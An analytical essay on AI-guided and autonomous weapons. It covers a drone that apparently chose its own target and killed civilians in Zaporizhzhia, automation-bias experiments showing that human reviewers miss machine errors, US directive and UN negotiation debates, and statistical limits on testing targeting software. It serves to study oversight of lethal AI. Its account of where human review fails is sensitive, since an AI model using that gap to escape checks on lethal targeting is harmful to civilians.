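On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation published on August 24. An expert quoted by the Times called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting system killing civilians.

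The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that looks like a small aeroplane. Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering it:

- It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator.
- It flew in a group of about six, and none of them was sending radio signals.
- It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.
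- The computer was not encrypted, so specialists could see the pictures of terrain it used to stay on course. They could also examine code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognize and attack.

The missing antenna shows that no operator was choosing the target during the flight, but it doesn't show that the software was, because a drone without an antenna could also fly to a fixed point and explode. The code is better evidence of target selection, though outsiders have to rely on Ukrainian specialists' account of it. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two drones of this type and photographed the computers inside, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target.

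If the investigators are right, people chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. Near the end of the flight, the software chose a target at the station, most likely the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone then failed to get round a building and exploded close by.

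The three people therefore died because the drone missed its target, and there is no sign that the software mistook them for soldiers or the propane tanks for something else. The more serious error was probably the decision to target a petrol station, which is a civilian object unless an army is using it. Meduza's account mentions no military use of this one. Better image recognition would not have corrected that decision, and better steering would have made the drone hit the propane tanks.

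Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the final choice, but it understates their role. They also selected a particular petrol station in a city, where they could expect to find people.

Residents have started covering gas tanks with slanting plastic sheets, hoping the drones won't recognize the shape, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. Camouflage that soldiers use to protect military tanks may now protect civilians too, if the software does depend on shape.

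Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and launching them in waves. Ukraine has tested its own against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and its former defence minister told the Times that those tests had killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends. Neither side has published how many drones it launched or what they hit.

The public record of drones choosing their own targets consists of one unconfirmed case in Libya, perhaps two dead soldiers and a truck near Bakhmut, and three dead civilians in Zaporizhzhia. A manufacturer described the Bakhmut test at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the account of Zaporizhzhia comes largely from Ukrainian officials. Both accounts may be accurate, but the record omits attacks that nobody had a reason to publicize. Of the weapons described here, only the Patriot has a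 record complete enough to give even a rough error rate, and its software is decades older than the image recognition in these drones.

### What a higher hit rate means

In Ukraine, a person still chooses the target for most AI-guided drones. The operator picks out a vehicle on the video feed, and the software locks on and steers the drone over the last stretch. This helps when jamming cuts the link between drone and operator. The Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24 reports that, according to experts, such technology has made Ukrainian drones considerably more effective, but it gives no hit rate.

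A hit rate is the share of drones that strike the object they were sent to strike. It roughly measures weapon accuracy, so it can rise a lot even if operators choose the wrong targets as often as before.

Suppose an army's operators aim 90 drones at lawful targets and 10 at civilian ones. With a hit rate of 20 per cent, the drones strike 18 lawful targets and 2 civilian ones. If guidance software raises the rate to 70 per cent, they strike 63 lawful targets and 7 civilian ones. The share of hits that are wrongful stays at one in ten, but the number of wrongful hits more than triples.

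The army might instead use the software to launch fewer drones. It would then need about 29 drones to strike the same 18 lawful targets, and would still hit about 2 civilian targets. Misses would fall from 80 to about 9, which would make people living near the targets safer, since a drone that misses can explode in someone's home. Whether better guidance helps civilians overall therefore depends partly on whether the army saves the extra drones or uses them to attack more targets.

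The hit rate also does not measure whether an attack was lawful. The drone in Zaporizhzhia counts as a miss, and reaching the propane tanks would have raised Russia's hit rate.

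## Can human review catch the machine's mistakes, and do the rules require it?

Armies that use AI in targeting usually answer worries about its mistakes by saying that a person checks each target it proposes before a strike. The Israeli military said this about Gaza. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV. This protection depends on how often the reviewer notices the machine's mistakes. In experiments people miss many such mistakes, and American policy does not require a review before every strike.

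### When the machine disagrees

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or they may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as some staff reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab.

Earlier experiments on automation bias mostly involved pilots. Evidence about military operators came largely from accidents, such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and from surveys of how much soldiers trusted AI.

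In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice pictures, they had ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch to it. The instructions described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

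Moderate knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. People who knew least about AI switched in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those who knew most.

Switching is only a rough measure of bias, though, because some of the advice was correct. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing.

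A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to a group who were better at it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were about the same age and had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of the rounds in which it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians.

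These percentages understate how often people gave way to the AI. They appear to cover every round with wrong advice, including those in which the participant had already made the same mistake and had nothing to change. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent. If they did as well in the real rounds, cadets gave up a correct answer about 11 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35 per cent.

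The same figures suggest that, when the AI was wrong, cadets would have finished with the right answer roughly 69 per cent of the time (77 minus 8) and civilians roughly 34 per cent. The true shares are probably lower, because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hidden.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and most had never had to identify a real target. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

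The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than trust. This figure is doubtful. The number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice.

People deferred far more in experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the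 participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random. It had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could mean killing children. When the robot disagreed with them, participants still changed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. In the laboratory, 72 per cent of first answers were right, but only 54 per cent of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than random guessing.

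Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which is mildly reassuring. The experiment was quite unlike real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge, and participants did not need military experience.

The most likely reason for the gap between the cadets and the drone players is that the cadets could check the machine's answers. In the easier rounds, they had a guide to the aircraft and could see enough of the picture to tell whether the machine was right. The drone players had only a fading memory of what they had seen, and those least sure of it were the most likely to give in to the machine.

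Unlike either group, real reviewers may never form their own view. Everyone in these experiments had to answer before seeing the machine's answer, but an analyst using Maven sees a yellow box around the suspected target from the start.

Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

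### If reviewers catch half

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the 100 mistakes and approve all 900 correct proposals, the army carries out 950 strikes, and 50 of them, or about one in 19, hit the wrong target.

If e is the share of proposals that are wrong, and c is the share of those that reviewers catch, then

share of proposals wrong and approved = e × (1 − c)

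Half is a plausible middle figure for the share of mistakes reviewers catch, since the cadets would have caught about two-thirds and the civilians about one-third. At the cadets' rate, about 31 of the 100 mistakes would get through. To let through only one, reviewers would have to catch 99 per cent. Review reduces errors, often by a lot, but it can eliminate them only if reviewers never miss one.

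Reviewers can also reject correct proposals. If they reject a tenth of the 900 correct ones, the army attacks 810 real targets and 50 wrong ones, so the share of wrongful strikes rises slightly, although the number of innocent people harmed stays the same. A reviewer who rejected every proposal would prevent all wrongful strikes but would also stop the army from attacking any real targets.

The formula also shows that making the machine more accurate can help less than expected if reviewers become less careful. If engineers cut its error rate from 10 to 4 per cent, but reviewers relax and catch only a tenth of its mistakes instead of half, the share of cases in which a mistake is approved falls only from 5 to 3.6 per cent.

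Suppose the machine makes 100 mistakes and each reviewer independently catches half of those that reach them. One reviewer would leave 50, two would leave 25, and three would leave about 12.

But reviewers who look at the same faulty data tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong proposals come from mislabelled pictures, which anyone who looks closely will notice, and 60 come from old or mistaken records. A perfectly attentive reviewer who sees only the picture and the record will catch the 40 and approve the 60, and so will ten such reviewers.

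This would happen to the schoolteacher who bought the rocket commander's old phone. The reviewer would find in the file a number that belonged to the commander, a history of calls to his fighters, and a house where the phone is every night. All three pieces of evidence rest on the same assumption, that the phone has not changed hands. Comparing a photograph of the man at his front door with one of the commander would expose the mistake in seconds.

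### What would improve the odds

The photograph helps because it could be right when the phone record is wrong. Reviewers need sources that fail for different reasons, such as recent images to check an old database or a person on the ground to check an intercepted call. Two reports that agree are less useful if both rely on the same sensor or the same mistaken assumption. According to Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, this kind of agreement misled the Patriot operators.

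Reviewers need time to consult independent sources. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can make 48 in an eight-hour shift, so checking 1,000 targets in one shift takes 21 people. A large military can supply that many, and ten minutes would have been enough to find the Minab school's website. An Israeli officer described reviews in Gaza that took about 20 seconds, which leaves time for little more than reading the target's name. Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, think that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and that the larger issue was how much uncertainty commanders accepted.

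A reviewer also needs to be able to say no. If superiors demand more targets, or an officer has to justify every refusal but no approval, approving becomes the easy choice. None of these experiments tested this pressure, because no participant answered to a superior. The system's default also affects the number of errors. A system that drops a target when nobody has finished checking it will make fewer wrongful strikes than one that goes ahead unless somebody objects, but it will also let more real targets escape. Waiting may be more dangerous than firing when the target is an incoming missile.

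Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people take time to think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but the team did not test them on targeting. Answering before seeing the advice is not enough, because their participants did that and most still deferred to the machine.

Honest information about how well the software has been tested may also help. The cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. The description made little difference to civilians. This helps only if the description is true, because an army that oversells its software will make attentive officers trust it more.

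### Control or judgment

Diplomats and lawyers have argued for years about what role a person must have, and two phrases dominate the debate. Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control", while the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security points out that neither has an agreed definition.

A weapon that selects its own targets can be under meaningful human control as the idea's main supporters use the term, though people often take it to mean that a person approves each strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a statement on treaty talks, says that a treaty should ban autonomous weapons that target people or that operate without meaningful human control, and should allow others only under such control. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles might meet this standard if a sailor who understands it watches and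 can switch it off.

Under this standard, the user has to know what the weapon is likely to do and be able to limit it. *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva in March by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes users' working understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks.

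The American standard requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment, but it does not specify how much judgment or when they must exercise it. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, the United States said the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. An officer might exercise all of that judgment before launch, by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target.

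The two standards could well give the same answer for a drone that hunts tanks over an empty desert for half an hour. They give different answers for a drone that searches the rocket commander's town for a man of a certain height with a certain phone. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch would ban it because it targets people. Under the American standard, senior officials could approve it if they judged that the officer launching it knew enough about the weapon and the town.

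### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The American standard, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve every strike. It requires realistic testing, trained operators, displays that operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions from the operator.

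Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before the forces receive them. These officials approve the weapon without seeing the particular targets it will later choose. A substantially changed algorithm or a new kind of target requires new approval.

Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that fire at objects rather than people to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. Exempting defensive systems makes sense against fast missiles, but the Patriot's record shows the risks.

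The directive also applies only to weapons. Maven is targeting software, so the directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target that Maven proposes and no rules on what other evidence an officer must consult. The law of war still requires every feasible precaution, but it largely leaves commanders to decide what is feasible, including when they want 1,000 targets by morning.

The Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop therefore describes current practice, which can change even if the directive does not. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no official statement ruling this out. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon quietly revised in April 2026 says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also warns of serious moral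 and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. No revised version seems to have become public by early December, but one may exist, since the Pentagon did not announce its new targeting doctrine either.

The memorandum refers to eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI. In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego objected that a hasty revision could cut testing and weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He also warned that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping the ally would then close its bases to American forces.

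The senator's worry is reasonable, but the memorandum need not weaken the rules. A revision could speed up the paperwork and keep the tests, or it could extend the directive to targeting software for the first time. Without the text, nobody outside the government can tell which course the Pentagon has taken.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

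On September 5, 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts finished a nonbinding set of "elements" for a possible agreement. The text describes what an autonomous weapon is, confirms that the law of war applies, and covers restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with that law, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

The group defined these weapons by what they can do rather than by what their makers intend. Before the group adopted the text, the chair recorded how it understood "specific group of targets", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. A weapon is autonomous if it chooses its own targets within a category, but not if it attacks only a particular formation that the planners have identified. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction.

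The text requires "control and human judgment", combining the campaigners' word "control" with the Americans' word "judgment". Italy's delegate said people could exercise these directly or indirectly. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard, does not require constant human control, and allows a weapon to act by itself within limits a person has authorized. So a state can accept the text and still launch weapons that choose their own targets.

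Earlier drafts were stricter. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from two days before the end, the chair explains one of the compromises. The draft would only ensure that a weapon can be understood, because it is difficult to ensure that users do understand it. This weakens review, because an officer who could have understood a system but never learned to is unlikely to notice when it goes wrong.

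Russia, the United States and some others won further cuts in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what disappeared:

- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- all international law other than the law of war;
- ethical considerations;
- the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

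The last cut probably matters most. The ICRC (2026) had argued in August that those requirements, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The prohibition still applies without them, but it is harder to tell whether a state is obeying it.

A May 2025 draft from these talks called for states to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible, according to Kahn and colleagues. The chair did not mention that clause when presenting the final elements. A separate political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for states to train the people who use or approve such systems so that they are less prone to automation bias.

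### The decision to keep talking until 2028

The convention's members met again in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

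The compromise came before dawn on November 21. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts have two more years to draft an instrument and will also recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

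States gave most of their reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria argued that the technology was spreading too fast for more open-ended discussion, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. South Africa also wanted negotiations, after more than a decade of talks. Outside the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that armies would soon depend on these weapons and be less willing to give them up. The UN human rights office feared that armed groups and criminals would get them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

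Russia replied that the law of war already covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It said the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how people control them. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It also proposed that states describe their practices to one another. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. India said rules must keep up with a fast-changing technology without stigmatizing it or hindering legitimate research. Turkey opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding treaty.

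Russia is right that existing law applies, and nobody in the talks denies it. But the law specifies little about what a user must know before launching a weapon that picks its own targets, and supporters of a treaty want to fill that gap. The claim that the weapons will reduce harm might be true, but no state has published error rates that would support it. The American request for technical work is more persuasive, since "meaningful human control" is vague and negotiators would have to define it precisely. That work could happen during treaty negotiations, though, so it is a weak reason for refusing to start them.

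Supporters of a treaty could move negotiations from the convention to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on these weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. India, South Korea and South Africa warned against splitting the talks between forums. A treaty made in the Assembly could be much stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel probably would not join.

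Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much AI targeting. The definition the experts agreed on covers systems that can attack by themselves. Lavender and Maven only propose targets, so an army could keep using them with 20-second reviews as long as an officer approved each strike.

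## Could testing show that a machine makes no errors?

If reviewers miss some of a machine's mistakes, an army that wants no wrongful strikes needs a machine that makes no mistakes. Testing can't prove that a machine meets that standard, because even a test with no mistakes only puts an upper limit on the error rate. A machine that errs once in a million decisions will almost always get through 1,000 trials without a mistake, so the result wouldn't distinguish it from a machine that never errs.

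### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same chance, p, of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Its chance of getting through one trial is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

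(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 100. If it were higher, they would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. More trials without a failure would lower this limit, but never to zero.

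Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. After 30 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out only a complication rate above roughly 10 per cent.

### 13,000 targets

The American campaign in Iran had struck more than 13,000 targets by April 6, 2026, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). A machine might have to work at that scale.

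A machine that chose 13,000 targets with an error rate of one in 1,000 would make about 13 wrong strikes. Its chance of making none would be about two in a million. To have a 95 per cent chance of making none, it would need an error rate that satisfies

(1 − p)^13,000 = 0.95

which gives a p of about four in a million. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence takes roughly 760,000 trials without a failure, or 58 times as many trials as the campaign had targets.

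Even a campaign with no wrong strikes would not show that a machine makes no errors. If all 13,000 strikes hit the right targets, the upper limit on the error rate would be about one in 4,300, so an army could still expect as many as three wrong strikes in the next campaign of that size.

Flight software can require far more testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

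Flight software takes so long to test partly because it handles ten or more inputs a second, and each is a chance to fail. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that handle inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. Targeting software is fairly slow, since 13,000 targets in 38 days is about one every four minutes. A computer running ten trials a second would finish 760,000 in about 21 hours.

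The hard part is finding 760,000 realistic cases for which the testers know the right answer. Someone has to establish who was in each house. If an army took the answers from its own target database, the Minab school would appear in the test as a naval building, and the software would be marked correct for recommending it as a target.

### What driverless cars have shown

The best public evidence on how to test a machine for rare, deadly mistakes comes from driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organization RAND, compared them with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its driverless cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

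Self-driving cars will probably have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. The answer was 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Smaller improvements would take even longer to demonstrate.

By June 2026, ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

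An outside study broadly supports the company. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American insurance industry institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than human drivers did. The researchers had to judge which crashes were of that kind, and the result is based on 64 of them. They could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

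So driverless cars provide good evidence for something like the weak form of the hope, but only for driving. Collecting that evidence took hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, under a rule requiring companies to report their crashes. Nobody has comparable evidence for autonomous weapons.

The same cars still turned out to have serious faults. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 of them because they might slow down for a flooded road but fail to stop. Regulators estimated that every one had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A month later, Waymo issued another recall because cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. In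 November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of incidents in construction zones.

### Why clean trials can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the real task. According to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), about 4,000 of the targets in Iran were dynamic. A test of fixed bases would reveal little about those. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 760,000 trials involve moving vehicles in snow, the upper limit on the error rate for such vehicles is one in 100, however well the software did on the rest.

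The rule also assumes that failures are independent. A software fault affects every car that runs the software, while a driver who misjudges a flooded road affects only one car. Similarly, testing a machine on a thousand nearly identical pictures of one tank is closer to running one trial than a thousand. Wrong strikes could also come in clusters. A machine that averages 13 per campaign might make none in the first nine campaigns, and so look flawless, then make 130 in the tenth, when the war moves somewhere its developers never photographed.

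An army might try to solve this by having three separately written programs vote on each target. If each wrongly approved one target in 1,000, and they failed independently, the chance of at least two approving the same wrong target would be

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in a million

That would be just good enough for a campaign of 13,000 targets, and testers would need only about 3,000 error-free trials to show that each program was reliable enough. The calculation fails if the programs tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

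Failures are even less random when an enemy is trying to cause them. Other drivers don't usually search for a road marking that confuses a robotaxi, but an army that finds a way to fool its opponent's software will use it repeatedly. A mistake that turns up once in a million random trials could then become common.

Updates also weaken old test results because, strictly speaking, a changed program is a new program that hasn't been tested. Most fixes probably help, but testers can't assume that a particular fix will. In late 2025, for example, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has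 received no citations since March 2026.

Engineers could try to extrapolate from the faults they have already fixed. Butler and Finelli did this for a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first and on less than 0.1 per cent after programmers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight standard once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

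*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post on an engineering mailing list, raises a reasonable objection to this counting. Nobody builds a car without taking precautions, so developers have grounds for confidence before it drives a mile. Test driving adds to that confidence. For example, if engineers think there is an even chance that a machine is flawless, and that otherwise it errs once in 1,000 decisions, 3,000 trials without an error should raise their confidence that it is flawless from 50 to about 95 per cent. If they had started at 10 per cent, the same result would raise it only to about 69 per cent.

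The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what the engineers believed beforehand, as the post acknowledges. It also depends on which error rates they considered. If the alternative to a flawless machine is one that errs once in ten million decisions, 3,000 clean trials should hardly change their minds.

### Simulation, proof and staged use

Simulation makes trials cheap and lets testers rehearse events too rare or dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. For targeting, testers could simulate thousands of streets in different weather. But they can only simulate cases they have thought of, and they might not think of a schoolteacher who buys a rocket commander's old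 phone. Such people also have to be about as common in the simulated town as in a real one.

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do, and then prove that the program meets it for every possible input instead of testing a sample. Butler and Finelli note that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification.

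Some parts of a weapon suit this method well. The rule "Never fire outside these coordinates, after this time, or once the operator has pressed stop" is easy to make precise. A proof could cover every case, provided the clock, position sensor and radio link work. Engineers might also prove that Arkin's ethical governor never permits a shot when one of its prohibitions applies. Johnson and Butler caution in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if designers build the system to allow them.

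"Never attack a civilian" is much harder to turn into a specification. The program's inputs are pixels, phone signals and database entries, so engineers would have to state exactly which combinations of these mean that a target is lawful. The phone gives off the same signals whether the commander or the schoolteacher is carrying it, so no rule based on those signals alone can tell the two men apart. Some legal terms, such as "excessive" harm, have no agreed meaning for engineers to write down.

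Engineers could still prove a conditional statement, such as "if the database is correct, the program will propose only military objects". In Minab the database was wrong, so the guarantee would not have applied. Better tools for finding proofs wouldn't change this, because engineers would still lack a correct statement to prove.

Staged use gathers evidence from real operations while limiting the damage from errors. An army could first have the software propose targets that nobody strikes, then let it attack warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea, and expand its use only after a set number of results without an error. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for self-driving cars, with pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate at each stage. Three hundred strikes at sea without an error would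 support a limit of one error in 100 strikes there, but would provide almost no evidence about the error rate in towns.

This works only if the army finds its errors. If investigators discover a share d of the wrong strikes, then n strikes with no discovered error support a limit of

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

The New York Times Magazine's investigation in Iraq found that the share of strikes that killed civilians was 31 times what the coalition reported. If an army overlooked wrong strikes to the same degree, a record of 13,000 strikes with no known errors would support only the conclusion that at most about one in 140 was wrong. As many as 93 people or buildings might have been wrongly struck without anyone recording it.

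### How few errors are few enough?

Showing that a machine errs less often than people do takes far less testing. If officers choose wrongly in 5 per cent of strikes and a machine in 4 per cent, about 2,500 strikes would give a good chance of confirming the difference, according to the formula Kalra and Paddock use for cars. This assumes an accurate figure for the officers' error rate, but no such figure is available yet.

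Testers would also have to choose which people to compare the machine with. Waymo publishes comparisons with all drivers in an area, including drunk and distracted ones, and also tests its software against a model of a sober, attentive driver. An army could compare a machine with its average unit or its most careful one. The careful unit is the fairer standard if the army could train the others to match it.

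Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He has a point, since keeping a safer car off the road until it is perfect would lead to more deaths. The argument applies to weapons only where a machine's strikes replace ones that people would otherwise have made.

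Someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable. Waymo decides for itself when a new version of its software is safe enough to release, and regulators can intervene afterwards, as California did. The Pentagon's directive calls for "acceptable levels" of failure without giving a number, and leaves the decision to officials in the same department that wants the weapon. That department also usually investigates when the weapon fails. The civilians most at risk generally live in another country and have no say in the decision.

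Anthropic, whose language model Claude is part of Maven, refused to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for that. Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company on March 4 after it refused to allow either this use or mass domestic surveillance.

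A legislature could set the limit instead and have an independent body count the errors. The legislature would need to limit the total number of wrongful strikes as well as the rate, because faster software can lead an army to strike more often.

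## Would a more capable AI remove the remaining errors?

A more capable AI would probably avoid many of the errors described so far. But it can avoid a mistake only if it can access information that would reveal it. Such information was available in Minab, where other records contradicted the database entry for the school.

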